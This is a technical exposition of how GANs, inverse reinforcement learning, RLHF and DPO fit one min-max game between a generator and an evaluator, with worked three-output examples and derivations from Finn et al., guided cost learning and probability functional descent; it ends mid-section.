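# Generative adversarial networks, inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based training as one min-max game

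## Background: four ways to train a generator, and the game theory they share

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), reinforcement learning (RL), inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are machine-learning methods that train one model to produce outputs, such as images, robot movements or written answers, and use a second function to score them. The methods come from different fields and use different terms, but all four fit one mathematical form, in which a generator works against an evaluator. The fit is more exact in some cases than in others. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proves that a particular kind of GAN and a particular IRL algorithm are the same procedure. The similarity between GANs and RLHF is looser.

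The generator is the model that produces outputs. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution π over outputs or sequences of actions, and RL researchers call it a policy. The evaluator is the function r that scores outputs. It is called the discriminator in GANs, the reward in RL, and the cost in much of IRL (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). Dai and Du (2026) call it the energy in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, where energy is low when reward would be high.

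### How each method trains

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN. What goes in is a set of examples, say photographs. One neural network, the generator, turns random noise into a sample. A second network, the discriminator, takes a sample x and returns D(x), the probability that x came from the examples and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two. The discriminator takes one or more small steps that raise

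V = E_p[log D(x)] + E_π[log(1 − D(x))],

where E_p is an average over real examples and E_π an average over generated ones. The generator then takes one step that lowers V. In their experiments Goodfellow and colleagues used a single discriminator step per generator step, the cheapest choice. What comes out is the generator, which makes a new sample in one pass; the discriminator has usually done its work by then.

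Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have replaced GANs as the standard way to generate images. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists steadier training and broader coverage of the data among their advantages. Much of today's adversarial training aims to make diffusion models faster. A diffusion model may need dozens of passes through a large network to produce one image, so developers train a student model to do it in one pass or a few, often with a discriminator that compares the student's outputs with real data or with the slow model's samples. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used only an adversarial loss to train a one-step version of SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model. The one-step model reached a Fréchet inception distance of 11.03, better than the many-step model it started from. (The measure compares the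 statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.) In *Stable Audio 3* (2026), a similar final stage turns a pre-trained audio model into a one-step generator.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function instead of examples. At step t the policy receives a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | sₜ). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The record of one run, τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …), is a trajectory, and Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes its probability as

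p(τ) = p(s₁) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Training changes only the factors π(aₜ | sₜ). It aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)], using the policy's own trajectories and their rewards as data. The designer writes the evaluator, and training does not change it.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this problem. It starts with demonstrations, which are trajectories from an expert such as a human driver, and looks for the reward under which the expert's behaviour is close to optimal. Demonstrations alone don't determine the reward, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. IRL methods therefore need a further assumption. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the probability of a demonstration grows exponentially with its reward. Many IRL algorithms learn a policy as well as a reward, because they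 have to compare the expert's trajectories with those the current reward would produce. Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to imitate the expert. It has no evaluator and fits the policy directly to the expert's action in each state. Finn and colleagues describe its weakness, which is that errors compound because a small mistake takes the policy to a state unlike those in the demonstrations, where another mistake is more likely.

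RLHF suits goals for which nobody can write down a reward, such as a helpful answer. The data are prompts, pairs of answers to each prompt, and people's choices between the two. A first stage fits a reward model, a network that gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), so that the answers people chose tend to score higher (the loss is a logistic function of the difference in scores). A second stage freezes this reward model and trains the language model by RL to maximise

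E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here π₀ is a fixed copy of the language model from before this stage, the KL term measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The result is a fine-tuned language model. Dai and Du treat the whole answer as one action, which makes this an RL problem with a single step.

### Entropy, divergence and occupancy

The entropy of a generator measures how widely it spreads its probability:

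H(π) = −Σₓ π(x) log π(x).

Entropy is zero when the generator always gives the same output and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n possible outputs are equally likely. Maximum-entropy RL adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the reward at every step, so the best policy keeps some randomness.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

KL(π‖p) = Σₓ π(x) log(π(x)/p(x)).

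KL(π‖p) is zero only when π and p agree, and infinite if π gives weight to an output that p rules out. Swapping the two distributions changes its value and, in practice, the faults a trained model tends to have. Training a model to make the data as likely as possible minimises KL(p‖π). Finn and colleagues explain that a model too simple to fit the data then covers every cluster of examples and puts much of its probability in the empty space between them, where an image would look like nothing in the data. Minimising KL(π‖p) tends to produce the opposite fault, a generator with realistic outputs but too little variety.

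If u is the uniform distribution over n outputs, then KL(π‖u) = log n − H(π), so rewarding the entropy H(π) has the same effect on training as penalizing the KL divergence from u.

Whole trajectories are unwieldy objects to compare. The occupancy measure is a shorter summary, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. For runs of T steps it is

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

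the expected number of times that the policy is in state s and takes action a. Dividing by T gives a probability distribution. For runs without a fixed end, researchers usually weight step t by γᵗ, with a discount γ below one, which keeps the sum finite. The expected total reward depends on the policy only through ρ: it equals the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs. The RL objective is thus an ordinary weighted sum of the evaluator's scores, with state-action pairs where a GAN has images. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) makes direct use of this. Its discriminator compares the expert's state-action pairs with the policy's, and at the optimum, as Dai and Du note, the two occupancy measures match.

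### Games and equilibria

A mathematical game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs that depend on all the players' choices. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks via stochastic Nash games* (2020), the players are the two networks of a GAN, and a strategy is a setting of a network's parameters. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this a game rather than an optimisation problem because each network's loss depends on both networks' parameters, but each network controls only its own.

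In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a single function V describes both payoffs. The GAN above is zero-sum, but the version people train often isn't. Early in training the discriminator can reject generated samples with near certainty. The term log(1 − D(x)) is then almost flat, so the generator gets little gradient to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(x) instead. This keeps the same fixed point and gives much stronger gradients early in training, but the two payoffs no longer sum to zero.

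A best response is the strategy that pays most against a given strategy of the other player. For a fixed generator, the discriminator's best response is

D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + π(x)),

the fraction of samples at x that are real when real and generated samples arrive in equal numbers. Ordinary RL is a best-response problem as well, since it looks for the best policy against an evaluator that never changes.

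A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a zero-sum game where the generator minimises V and the discriminator maximises it, a pair (π⋆, D⋆) is an equilibrium if

V(π⋆, D) ≤ V(π⋆, D⋆) ≤ V(π, D⋆)

for every π and every D. With no limits on either network, a GAN has such an equilibrium at π⋆ = p and D⋆ = ½ everywhere, with V = log ½ + log ½ = −log 4. Both inequalities are easy to check. When generated and real samples have the same distribution, no discriminator can do better than ½. When the discriminator returns ½ for everything, every generator gets the same V, so a change of generator gains nothing. The second point is a little odd, because it means that the equilibrium discriminator gives the generator no reason to stay at p. Other generators fail to be part of an equilibrium with it only because the discriminator could then improve.

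In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first, anticipating the other's best response. If the generator leads, the outcome is the minimum over π of the maximum over D. If the discriminator leads, it is the maximum over D of the minimum over π. Going second is never a handicap in a zero-sum game, and hence

max_D min_π V ≤ min_π max_D V.

Matching pennies shows how large the gap can be. Two people each lay down a coin. One wins if the faces match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who lays a coin first, in plain view, always loses. If each person tosses their coin instead, the order no longer matters, and that pair of random strategies is the game's Nash equilibrium.

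For the unrestricted GAN the order does not matter either; *Game of GANs* (2021), a survey, gives the value as −log 4 for both orders. The classical theorems that guarantee such equality require V to be convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's. With real networks, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, V is neither convex in the generator's parameters nor concave in the discriminator's, so the order of moves may affect where training ends. RLHF always trains the reward model first and the policy second, but the first stage fits the reward model to people's choices without anticipating the policy's response, as a leader would.

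### Two meanings of "reference"

Papers on these methods use the word "reference" for two different distributions. One is the target distribution p, which the generator should match. Mao and colleagues use the word in this sense when they compare a student model's distribution with a "reference" distribution, that of the slower teacher which the student has to imitate. The other is the anchor policy π₀, a fixed model from which training penalises the generator for moving away. This is the "reference policy" of RLHF, and also of *RSPO* (2025) and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which train language models through games between two policies and penalise both for moving away from the anchor.

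A generator has finished training when it equals its target distribution. In RLHF, the anchor policy is instead the starting point, so a generator that still equals it has not learned anything yet.

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, need both distributions at once. They begin with an image model π₀ that falls short of the data p, and they look for a reward that would make RL, with a KL penalty of weight one towards π₀, end exactly at p. RL of this kind leads to a policy proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)). Setting that equal to p(x) gives, up to a constant,

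r(x) = log(p(x)/π₀(x)),

which is high for images that are more common in the data than in the model's output. To estimate this ratio, they train a discriminator to tell real images from samples of π₀ and then use its score as a fixed reward. The discriminator works on features from a pre-trained encoder, so the method can correct only differences that show up in those features. Even so, the Fréchet inception distance of one image model, SiT, fell from 9.38 to 2.62.

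A pre-trained model can be the target, the anchor or neither, depending on how the training uses it. For Beltran-Velez and colleagues, it is the anchor. In *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026), an eight-step teacher supplies the samples that the discriminator treats as real, so the teacher's distribution is the target. In the method of Li and colleagues, the pre-trained model provides the student's initial weights, but the target is a set of real images and no penalty ties the student to its starting point, so the pre-trained model is neither target nor anchor.

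### A case with three outputs

We can work out most of these quantities by hand in a small example. Suppose a generator has three possible outputs, A, B and C. Their probabilities are p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under the target distribution and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) under the current generator. The generator produces A too rarely, B at the right rate and C too often. There is only one step and no state, so the occupancy measure is q.

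## The common objective and how each method fills it in

The common form is a min-max problem. Training looks for the π that minimises, and the r that maximises,

L(π, r) = E_p[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r) + λΩ(π).

A higher score is always better, so a cost or an energy is written as −r. The first two terms are the gap between the average score of outputs from the target distribution p and the average score of the generator's outputs. Maximising over r finds the scoring rule that best separates the two distributions. If some r gives a gap of 1, then 10r gives a gap of 10, so the gap alone has no upper limit whenever the distributions differ. The evaluator penalty ψ(r) sets a limit. It may rise smoothly with the size of the scores, or it may be zero for a permitted set of evaluators and infinite for all others. The generator regulariser Ω(π), with weight λ, is a loss that depends only on the generator.

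When r is fixed, the generator maximises E_π[r] − λΩ(π), which is an RL problem. Without a regulariser, the best response puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. If Ω(π) = −H(π), the best response gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r/λ).

The formula above adds Ω as a loss, so Ω is −H(π) for entropy and KL(π‖π₀) for the anchor penalty. *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) uses almost the same formula, with a cost in place of r, but subtracts Ω(π). Its Ω is a concave function such as entropy, and subtracting entropy from a loss rewards variety. Replacing that Ω with RLHF's KL penalty but keeping the minus sign would reward the generator for moving away from the anchor policy, the reverse of RLHF. Suppose the anchor policy produces three outputs A, B and C with probabilities π₀ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the evaluator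 scores all three equally. Adding λKL(π‖π₀) to the loss makes the anchor itself the best generator, whereas subtracting it makes the best generator always produce A, the anchor's least likely output, because this drives the divergence to its maximum of log 5.

### Absorbing the GAN's logarithms

The GAN loss V = E_p[log D(x)] + E_π[log(1 − D(x))] contains logarithms where the common objective has plain averages of a score. A change of variable removes the difference. Let

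r(x) = −log(1 − D(x)),

which is close to zero when the discriminator is sure that x is generated and grows without limit as D(x) approaches one. The second term of V is then exactly −E_π[r]. Since D = 1 − e⁻ʳ, the first term is E_p[log(1 − e⁻ʳ)], and adding and subtracting E_p[r] gives

V = E_p[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r), with ψ(r) = E_p[r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ)].

The penalty is infinite if any score is zero or negative. Jarboui and Perchet use the same ψ, written for costs.

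In the example with three outputs, where p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the best discriminator returns 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.17 for C. The scores r are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.18. They average 1.06 under the target and 0.58 under the generator, a gap of 0.48. The penalty is 1.62, so the objective is 0.48 − 1.62 = −1.14, which equals V for this discriminator. If q equalled p, the best discriminator would give a lower V of −log 4, about −1.39.

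This works for the zero-sum GAN only. No single L describes the two losses of the version that people usually train.

### Six methods side by side

| Method | Target distribution | Evaluator | Generator regulariser | Order of moves | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN (zero-sum) | Real data | −log(1 − D), for any discriminator D | None | Alternating steps | Identity |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Expert trajectories | A learned reward | Negative entropy, λ = 1 | Reward first; policy solved anew after each change of reward | Identity |
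| GAIL | Expert's occupancy measure | −log(1 − D) on state-action pairs | Negative entropy | Alternating steps | Identity |
| RL | None | One given reward | None, or negative entropy | Policy only | Identity, but the maximisation is empty |
| RLHF | None in the second stage | Reward model fitted to people's choices, then frozen | KL to the anchor policy | Reward model, then policy | Identity for the second stage, analogy for the whole |
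| DPO | None | Implicit reward, computed from the policy | KL to the anchor policy, inside the implicit reward | One minimisation | Derived from RLHF; not an instance |

Maximum-entropy IRL doesn't look like a game at first. It gives a trajectory τ the probability exp(r(τ))/Z, where r(τ) is the total reward, and chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. This means maximising E_p[r] − log Z, in which no generator appears. The generator comes in through the partition function. Write p_r for the distribution exp(r)/Z. For every π,

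E_π[r] + H(π) = log Z − KL(π‖p_r),

so the left side is largest when π = p_r, and its largest value is log Z. Putting that maximum in place of log Z turns the likelihood problem into

max_r min_π E_p[r] − E_π[r] − H(π).

This is the common objective with λ = 1, Ω = −H and no penalty on r. In practice, researchers restrict r to weighted sums of chosen features or to a neural network, which amounts to a penalty that is zero for every allowed r and infinite for any other. Dai and Du derive the same min-max problem for energy-based models in general. They also point out that, in random environments, a maximum over all trajectory distributions includes some that change the environment's transition probabilities, which a policy cannot do. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later variant, allows only the trajectories that a policy can produce under the true dynamics.

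GAIL combines the GAN's penalty with IRL's entropy term. Its loss is the GAN loss on state-action pairs minus λH(π), and RL trains the policy on the reward −log(1 − D), the same r as above. GAIL grew out of IRL, but Dai and Du note that its discriminator does not recover the expert's reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator returns ½ everywhere, as in a GAN.

Ordinary RL is the degenerate case in which ψ is zero for one reward function r₀ and infinite for every other. Only r₀ can then attain the maximum, so the objective reduces to E_p[r₀] − E_π[r₀] + λΩ(π). The first term does not depend on π, so any target distribution leads to the same policy.

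The second stage of RLHF is RL with a regulariser, and it fits for the same reason. Its first stage does not carry out the maximisation in L. Fitting the reward model maximises the likelihood of people's choices between pairs of answers, and neither the gap E_p[r] − E_π[r] nor the current generator appears in that loss. People often describe RLHF as a GAN with a frozen discriminator. The reward model does sit where the discriminator sits, but a discriminator learns to tell two sources apart, and a reward model learns which of two answers people prefer, even when both answers come from the same model. (Under further assumptions RLHF does become a min-max problem, though a different one.)

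Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs with no separate reward model. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

DPO substitutes this implicit reward into RLHF's reward-model loss. That loss depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and the policy is the only unknown. The common objective requires an r that can vary while π stays fixed, but in DPO changing either one changes the other, so there is no second player.

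### From apprenticeship learning to a common form

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire cast imitation as a game well before GANs existed, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). They assumed that the unknown reward was a weighted average of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars. An opponent picks the weights under which the learner does worst relative to the expert, and the learner picks the policy that does best against those weights. This is the common objective with no generator regulariser and with evaluators restricted to these weighted averages. Because the weights cannot be negative, the learner does not have to match the expert. A policy that beats the expert on every feature makes the gap negative under every permitted reward, so it scores better under the objective than a perfect imitation.

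In 2016 several groups connected GANs to this older work. Finn and colleagues proved the equivalence for GANs whose discriminator contains the generator's exact density. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced GAIL. David Pfau and Oriol Vinyals compared GANs with actor-critic methods, which are RL algorithms in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are.

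Jarboui and Perchet build their formulation around general functions ψ and Ω, but their aim was to correct a specific bias in IRL. Discounting gives states late in a run almost no weight when the algorithm compares the learner with the expert, so they gave those states more weight. For this version, they proved that inferring a cost from the expert and then running RL on that cost leads to the same policy as solving the min-max problem over policies and costs directly. The resulting policy and cost form a Nash equilibrium. Classical IRL has the same property, which is why the "reward first" order in the table leads to the same policy as a game in which the policy moves first. The proof needs ψ to be convex and Ω to be concave (in their sign convention) as a function of how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The proof does not cover neural networks trained by gradient steps.

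Dai and Du's tutorial is the most recent of these frameworks and by far the broadest. It describes each method by an energy, a procedure for sampling from it or minimising it, and a way of fitting it to data. Its summary table has 35 rows and covers logistic regression, word embeddings and diffusion models as well as the methods here. The framework makes some distinctions that the common objective does not. For instance, the Wasserstein GAN fits the common objective as neatly as any method, since it maximises a plain gap E_p[r] − E_π[r] over functions whose slope never exceeds one. This gap also resembles the usual loss for fitting an energy-based model, but Dai and Du call this a resemblance "only in form". Maximum likelihood needs the generator to sample from exp(r)/Z, and the Wasserstein GAN has no entropy term to make it do so.

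### The evaluator as a derivative

Chu, Blanchet and Glynn (2019), in *Probability Functional Descent*, started from a different place and explained where the evaluator comes from. They begin with a single loss J(π) that assigns a number to a whole distribution, and with no second player. To reduce J, a generator needs to know which outputs to produce more often. Mix a small amount ε of another distribution ν into π. To first order, J changes by

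ε(E_ν[Ψ] − E_π[Ψ]),

where Ψ(x) measures how fast the loss rises as the generator produces x more often. Statisticians call Ψ the influence function. It is the derivative of J with respect to π, and −Ψ is an evaluator, since outputs with a high −Ψ are the ones whose extra probability lowers the loss most.

Probability functional descent alternates between estimating Ψ at the current generator and changing the generator to lower E_π[Ψ]. In a GAN, these are the discriminator's step and the generator's step. The GAN's J is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between π and p. Chu and colleagues show that its influence function is ½ log(1 − D), where D is the best discriminator. This is −r apart from the factor of one half, which comes from how they scale the loss.

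We can test the claim on the three outputs. The scores of A and C were 1.386 and 0.182, so moving one percentage point of probability from C to A should lower V by 0.01 × (1.386 − 0.182) = 0.0120. Recomputing V with the new generator and its own best discriminator gives a fall of 0.0118. The two differ slightly because the derivative changes as the generator moves, which is also why a GAN has to keep updating its discriminator.

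Variational inference, a method from Bayesian statistics, fits the same scheme. It approximates the posterior, the distribution of a hidden quantity z given data x, when an exact calculation is too hard. It does this by fitting a simpler distribution q(z) to minimise J = KL(q‖posterior). The influence function is log[q(z)/(p(x | z)p(z))]. If all three densities are known, a computer can evaluate this function directly, so no opponent has to learn it. If q or the prior p(z) has no known density, an algorithm called adversarial variational Bayes estimates their ratio by training a classifier, which acts much like a discriminator.

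In RL, J is minus the expected total reward. Its influence function is minus the advantage, weighted by how often the policy reaches each state. The advantage of an action is how much more future reward is expected from taking it now and then following the policy than from following the policy throughout. Computing the advantage exactly and switching to the best action in every state gives policy iteration, a classical algorithm from 1960. Estimating the advantage with a neural network and taking a gradient step gives an actor-critic method.

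The advantage changes as the policy changes, even though the reward stays fixed, because the value of an action depends on what the policy will do later. The reward is the derivative of expected reward with respect to the occupancy measure, in which expected reward is linear, while the advantage is the derivative with respect to the action probabilities in each state. A critic in RL therefore keeps learning, like the discriminator in a GAN, but only to update its estimates of the advantage under a fixed reward.

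The min-max form appears when J is convex. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangents, so J(π) equals the maximum over functions φ of E_π[φ] − J*(φ), where J*, the convex conjugate, sets the height of each tangent. Chu and colleagues prove that the maximising φ, if there is one, is an influence function. Minimising J is thus the same as solving

min_π max_φ E_π[φ] − J*(φ),

and with r = −φ and ψ(r) = E_p[r] + J*(−r) this is the common objective without Ω. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the substitution φ = ½ log(1 − D) − ½ log 2 gives back the original GAN loss.

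On this account, an adversary is one of several ways to estimate a derivative. Chu and colleagues class the original and Wasserstein GANs as methods that use convex duality. They place the non-saturating GAN, in which the generator maximises log D, under binary classification. It fits there exactly if the generator instead minimises the sum of its two usual losses. The generator's steps then follow the derivative of KL(π‖p), which the discriminator estimates by telling real samples from generated ones.

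RL needs one more step because its J is not convex as Chu and colleagues first define it, with an arbitrary distribution over states. It becomes convex when they set that distribution to the one the policy visits. Duality then leads to a known algorithm, the dual actor-critic, in which the policy plays against a value function V(s). This opponent penalizes state-action frequencies that the environment's dynamics could not produce, rather than choosing the reward.

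### How much the form explains

The duality argument also shows how little it takes to fit. Any well-behaved convex loss on distributions can take the common form. Even maximum-likelihood training, which has no evaluator, can do so:

KL(p‖π) = max over r > 0 of E_p[log r] − E_π[r] + 1.

The maximum is at r = p/π, which is (3, 1, 0.2) for the three outputs. Behavioural cloning is maximum likelihood applied to an expert's actions, so it can also be written as a game against an opponent, even though it doesn't train one. The template can fit such methods because ψ may depend on the target distribution in any way. The only real restriction is on the generator's side, where π must enter through a plain average of scores, apart from Ω. Fitting the template is therefore weak evidence that a method behaves like the others in the table.

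An identity is more informative, because a theorem proved for one side also holds for the other. Chu and colleagues prove, for instance, a chain rule by which the gradient of J with respect to the generator's parameters equals the gradient of E_π[Ψ] with Ψ held fixed. This justifies freezing a perfectly trained discriminator while updating the generator. The same rule implies the gradient formula for the Wasserstein GAN and the policy gradient theorem, on which actor-critic methods rest. No comparable theorem carries over from GANs to the whole RLHF procedure. The proof that a GAN's generator ends at p, for example, relies on a discriminator that responds to every change in the generator, which a frozen reward model does not do.

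Writing out the terms also shows that the gradient penalty that stabilises many GANs and RLHF's KL penalty have different roles, though some comparisons pair them because both restrain training. The gradient penalty limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change between similar outputs, so it belongs in ψ. The KL penalty limits how far the language model can move from the anchor, so it belongs in Ω. Smoothing the reward model would not stop the policy from drifting, nor would keeping the policy close to its anchor make the reward model smoother.

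Even an exact match between two methods does not settle how well they work in practice. Dai and Du say their framework does not show which method works better, since two methods that fit the same energy can perform very differently depending on the architecture and how they estimate it. Chu and colleagues hoped that techniques would move between fields. Because limiting the slope of the discriminator seems to make GANs more stable, they asked whether the same limit on the estimated advantage would stabilise deep RL. Their framework shows which function to constrain, but experiments are needed to find out whether the constraint helps.

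## Why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a GAN

Finding the reward that makes an expert's demonstrations most likely is equivalent to finding the equilibrium of a certain game. One IRL algorithm for this problem makes the same updates as a GAN with a specially built discriminator. We write q(τ) for the probability that the generator produces trajectory τ, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. For now, we assume that the environment is deterministic, so the starting state and the actions determine the trajectory.

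### From likelihood to a game

Under the maximum-entropy model p_r(τ) = exp(r(τ))/Z, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is E_p[r] − log Z. The first term only requires scoring the demonstrations. The second is hard, because Z is a sum over every trajectory that could have happened. The first IRL methods of this kind computed Z exactly by dynamic programming, which works only in small, discrete problems with known dynamics. Taking the gradient with respect to the reward's parameters gives

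E_p[∇r] − E_{p_r}[∇r],

and the second average needs samples from p_r, which are also hard to get.

A generator offers a way around this, because log Z is also the maximum over q of E_q[r] + H(q), reached at q = p_r. This variational form of log Z replaces a sum over all trajectories with a search for the best generator, and that search is maximum-entropy RL on the current reward. The likelihood problem becomes the game

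max_r min_q E_p[r] − E_q[r] − H(q).

For a fixed generator, the gradient for the reward is E_p[∇r] − E_q[∇r], so gradient ascent raises the reward on demonstrations and lowers it on the generator's samples. The likelihood gradient is the same except that its second expectation is over p_r instead of q.

The substitution is accurate only while the generator stays close to optimal for the current reward. E_q[r] + H(q) never exceeds log Z, so with a suboptimal generator the objective overestimates the likelihood of the demonstrations. As Dai and Du point out, updating the reward then improves a bound on the likelihood but may not improve the likelihood itself. The example with three outputs shows how large the gap can get. Suppose the target distribution is p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the current generator is q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the reward is (t, 0, −t). If the generator is frozen, the game's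 objective is 0.8t − 1.03, which grows without limit as t increases. The true log-likelihood rises only until t is about 0.83, and at t = 2 it is lower than at t = 0.

When both players are at their optimum, the reward is r = log p plus any constant. With the constant at zero, the rewards of A, B and C are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and Z = 1. The generator's best response is q = p. Its average reward of −0.90 and its entropy of 0.90 add up to log Z = 0. The reward cannot improve either, because E_p[∇r] = E_q[∇r].

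Without the entropy term, this balance fails. The matching generator earns an average reward of −0.90, while one that always produces A earns −0.51, so the best response to the correct reward is to put all probability on A. With the entropy term, always producing A still scores −0.51 in total, but the matching generator scores 0.

### Guided cost learning

Importance sampling is another way to estimate Z from a generator. Multiplying and dividing each term of Z by q(τ) gives Z = E_q[exp(r(τ))/q(τ)] for any q that gives every trajectory positive probability, so one can draw samples from q and average exp(r(τ))/q(τ). This estimate can be noisy. With r = log p and the current generator q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the three outputs contribute 3, 1 and 0.2. Their average under q is the correct Z = 1, but the average of a few samples could be very different. If q = p, every sample contributes exactly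 1. The best generator for importance sampling is therefore p_r, which also attains the maximum in the variational form.

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) used this idea to learn costs for robots whose dynamics are unknown. It trains the sampler, whereas earlier sample-based methods drew trajectories from a uniform distribution or from the neighbourhood of the demonstrations. In each round, the robot runs the current policy, and the algorithm adds the new trajectories to those from earlier rounds. The algorithm updates the cost, a neural network, with an importance-sampling estimate of Z. It then improves the policy under the new cost, limiting how far the policy can move in one round. Adding an entropy reward to this policy step leads to q = p_r. Guided cost learning updates the reward during a single run of RL, while many older IRL methods solved a complete RL problem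 after every change of reward. With this method, a PR2 robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel also found that two details of the estimate mattered. The first was the importance weights, which correct for the difference between q and p_r that the plain game gradient ignores. Some earlier work had dropped them, but this made the likelihood estimate inconsistent, and the method failed to recover good costs. The second was adding demonstrations to the generated samples. Without them, the objective often became unbounded when batches were small, because the algorithm could keep raising the reward of a demonstration missing from the samples without raising the estimate of Z. A GAN's discriminator also trains on this mixture of demonstrations and generated trajectories.

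### A discriminator that contains the generator's density

An ordinary GAN trains a network to output the value of the best discriminator, p/(p + q), directly. Finn and colleagues, in their paper on GANs and IRL, observed that if q(τ) can be computed, only p is unknown. They therefore put the known value of q into the formula and used the maximum-entropy model for p:

D(τ) = (exp(r(τ))/Z) / (exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

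The discriminator is a standard classifier except that its log-odds have the form r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). The network outputs r, −log Z is a trainable bias, and the program subtracts log q. The discriminator is optimal when exp(r)/Z = p, regardless of the generator, whereas an ordinary discriminator has to learn log(p/q), which changes whenever the generator does. Finn and colleagues suggested that this fixed optimum might make training considerably more stable.

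They then proved three facts, which together show that training this GAN is guided cost learning.

**The bias estimates the partition function.** Let μ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and generated trajectories, and let

μ̃ = ½ exp(r)/Z + ½ q

be the discriminator's model of its density. Apart from a constant, the discriminator's loss is

log Z − E_p[r] − E_q[log q] + 2E_μ[log μ̃].

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

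Z = E_μ[exp(r)/μ̃],

which is an importance-sampling estimate that uses the mixture as the sampling distribution. It is not always exact, because μ̃ uses the current model in place of the unknown density of the demonstrations. For the three outputs with r = 0 everywhere, the true Z is 3, but the loss is lowest at about 3.37. The error disappears once exp(r)/Z matches p.

**The reward's gradients agree.** Differentiating the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward's parameters gives

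−E_p[∇r] + E_μ[(exp(r)/Z) ∇r/μ̃].

Guided cost learning gives the same expression if it uses the same estimate of Z and treats the importance weights as constants. This expression is an estimate of the likelihood gradient and can differ from the exact one. In the example with r = 0, both methods raise the reward of A and lower that of C, as exact maximum likelihood would, but only about half as strongly.

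**The generator's loss is cost minus entropy.** The generator minimises the sum of the two usual GAN losses, E_q[log(1 − D) − log D]. Each term has the same denominator, which cancels and leaves

E_q[log q − r + log Z] = log Z − E_q[r] − H(q).

The discriminator's parameters stay fixed during this step, so log Z is a constant and the remaining terms are the policy loss of maximum-entropy RL. The entropy term comes from the log q inside the discriminator, so it doesn't need to be added separately.

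The procedure is a GAN in the usual sense, since it alternates between training a classifier and training a generator. Its solution is the equilibrium of the zero-sum game over r and q, although the discriminator and generator do not share a single payoff, because the generator is trained on the sum of two losses.

The construction needs a generator whose density is easy to compute. Autoregressive models, which produce a sequence one element at a time and give a probability for each choice, meet this condition. So do normalizing flows, which turn noise into data through an invertible function, but the usual GAN generator for images does not. When the density is available, one could also train the generator by maximum likelihood, without a discriminator. Finn and colleagues argue that learning a reward can still help, because a flexible scoring function is much easier to design than an equally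 flexible generator. One then fits the reward by maximum likelihood and trains the generator to minimise KL(q‖p_r), which favours realistic outputs over complete coverage.

### Why an ordinary discriminator ends up flat

When the generator matches the data, D is ½ everywhere in either kind of GAN. In an ordinary GAN the log-odds are the network's entire output, so the network outputs zero everywhere and contains no reward. In the construction above, log-odds of zero mean that r − log Z = log q = log p, so r still fully describes the target distribution.

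*Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) gives a general explanation of why the evaluator, here the discriminator, ends up giving every output the same score. An ordinary GAN generator is trained only on the discriminator's score. If the generator has matched the data distribution p but the score still differs between outputs, the generator will move towards the higher-scoring outputs and away from p. It can stay at p only if the scores are equal or a second training signal cancels their differences.

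They added such a signal, a convex function Ω(q) of the generator's distribution, to the plain gap between average scores. They proved that at the optimum q = p and, for outputs that occur in the data,

r(x) = ∂Ω/∂q(x) at q = p, plus a constant.

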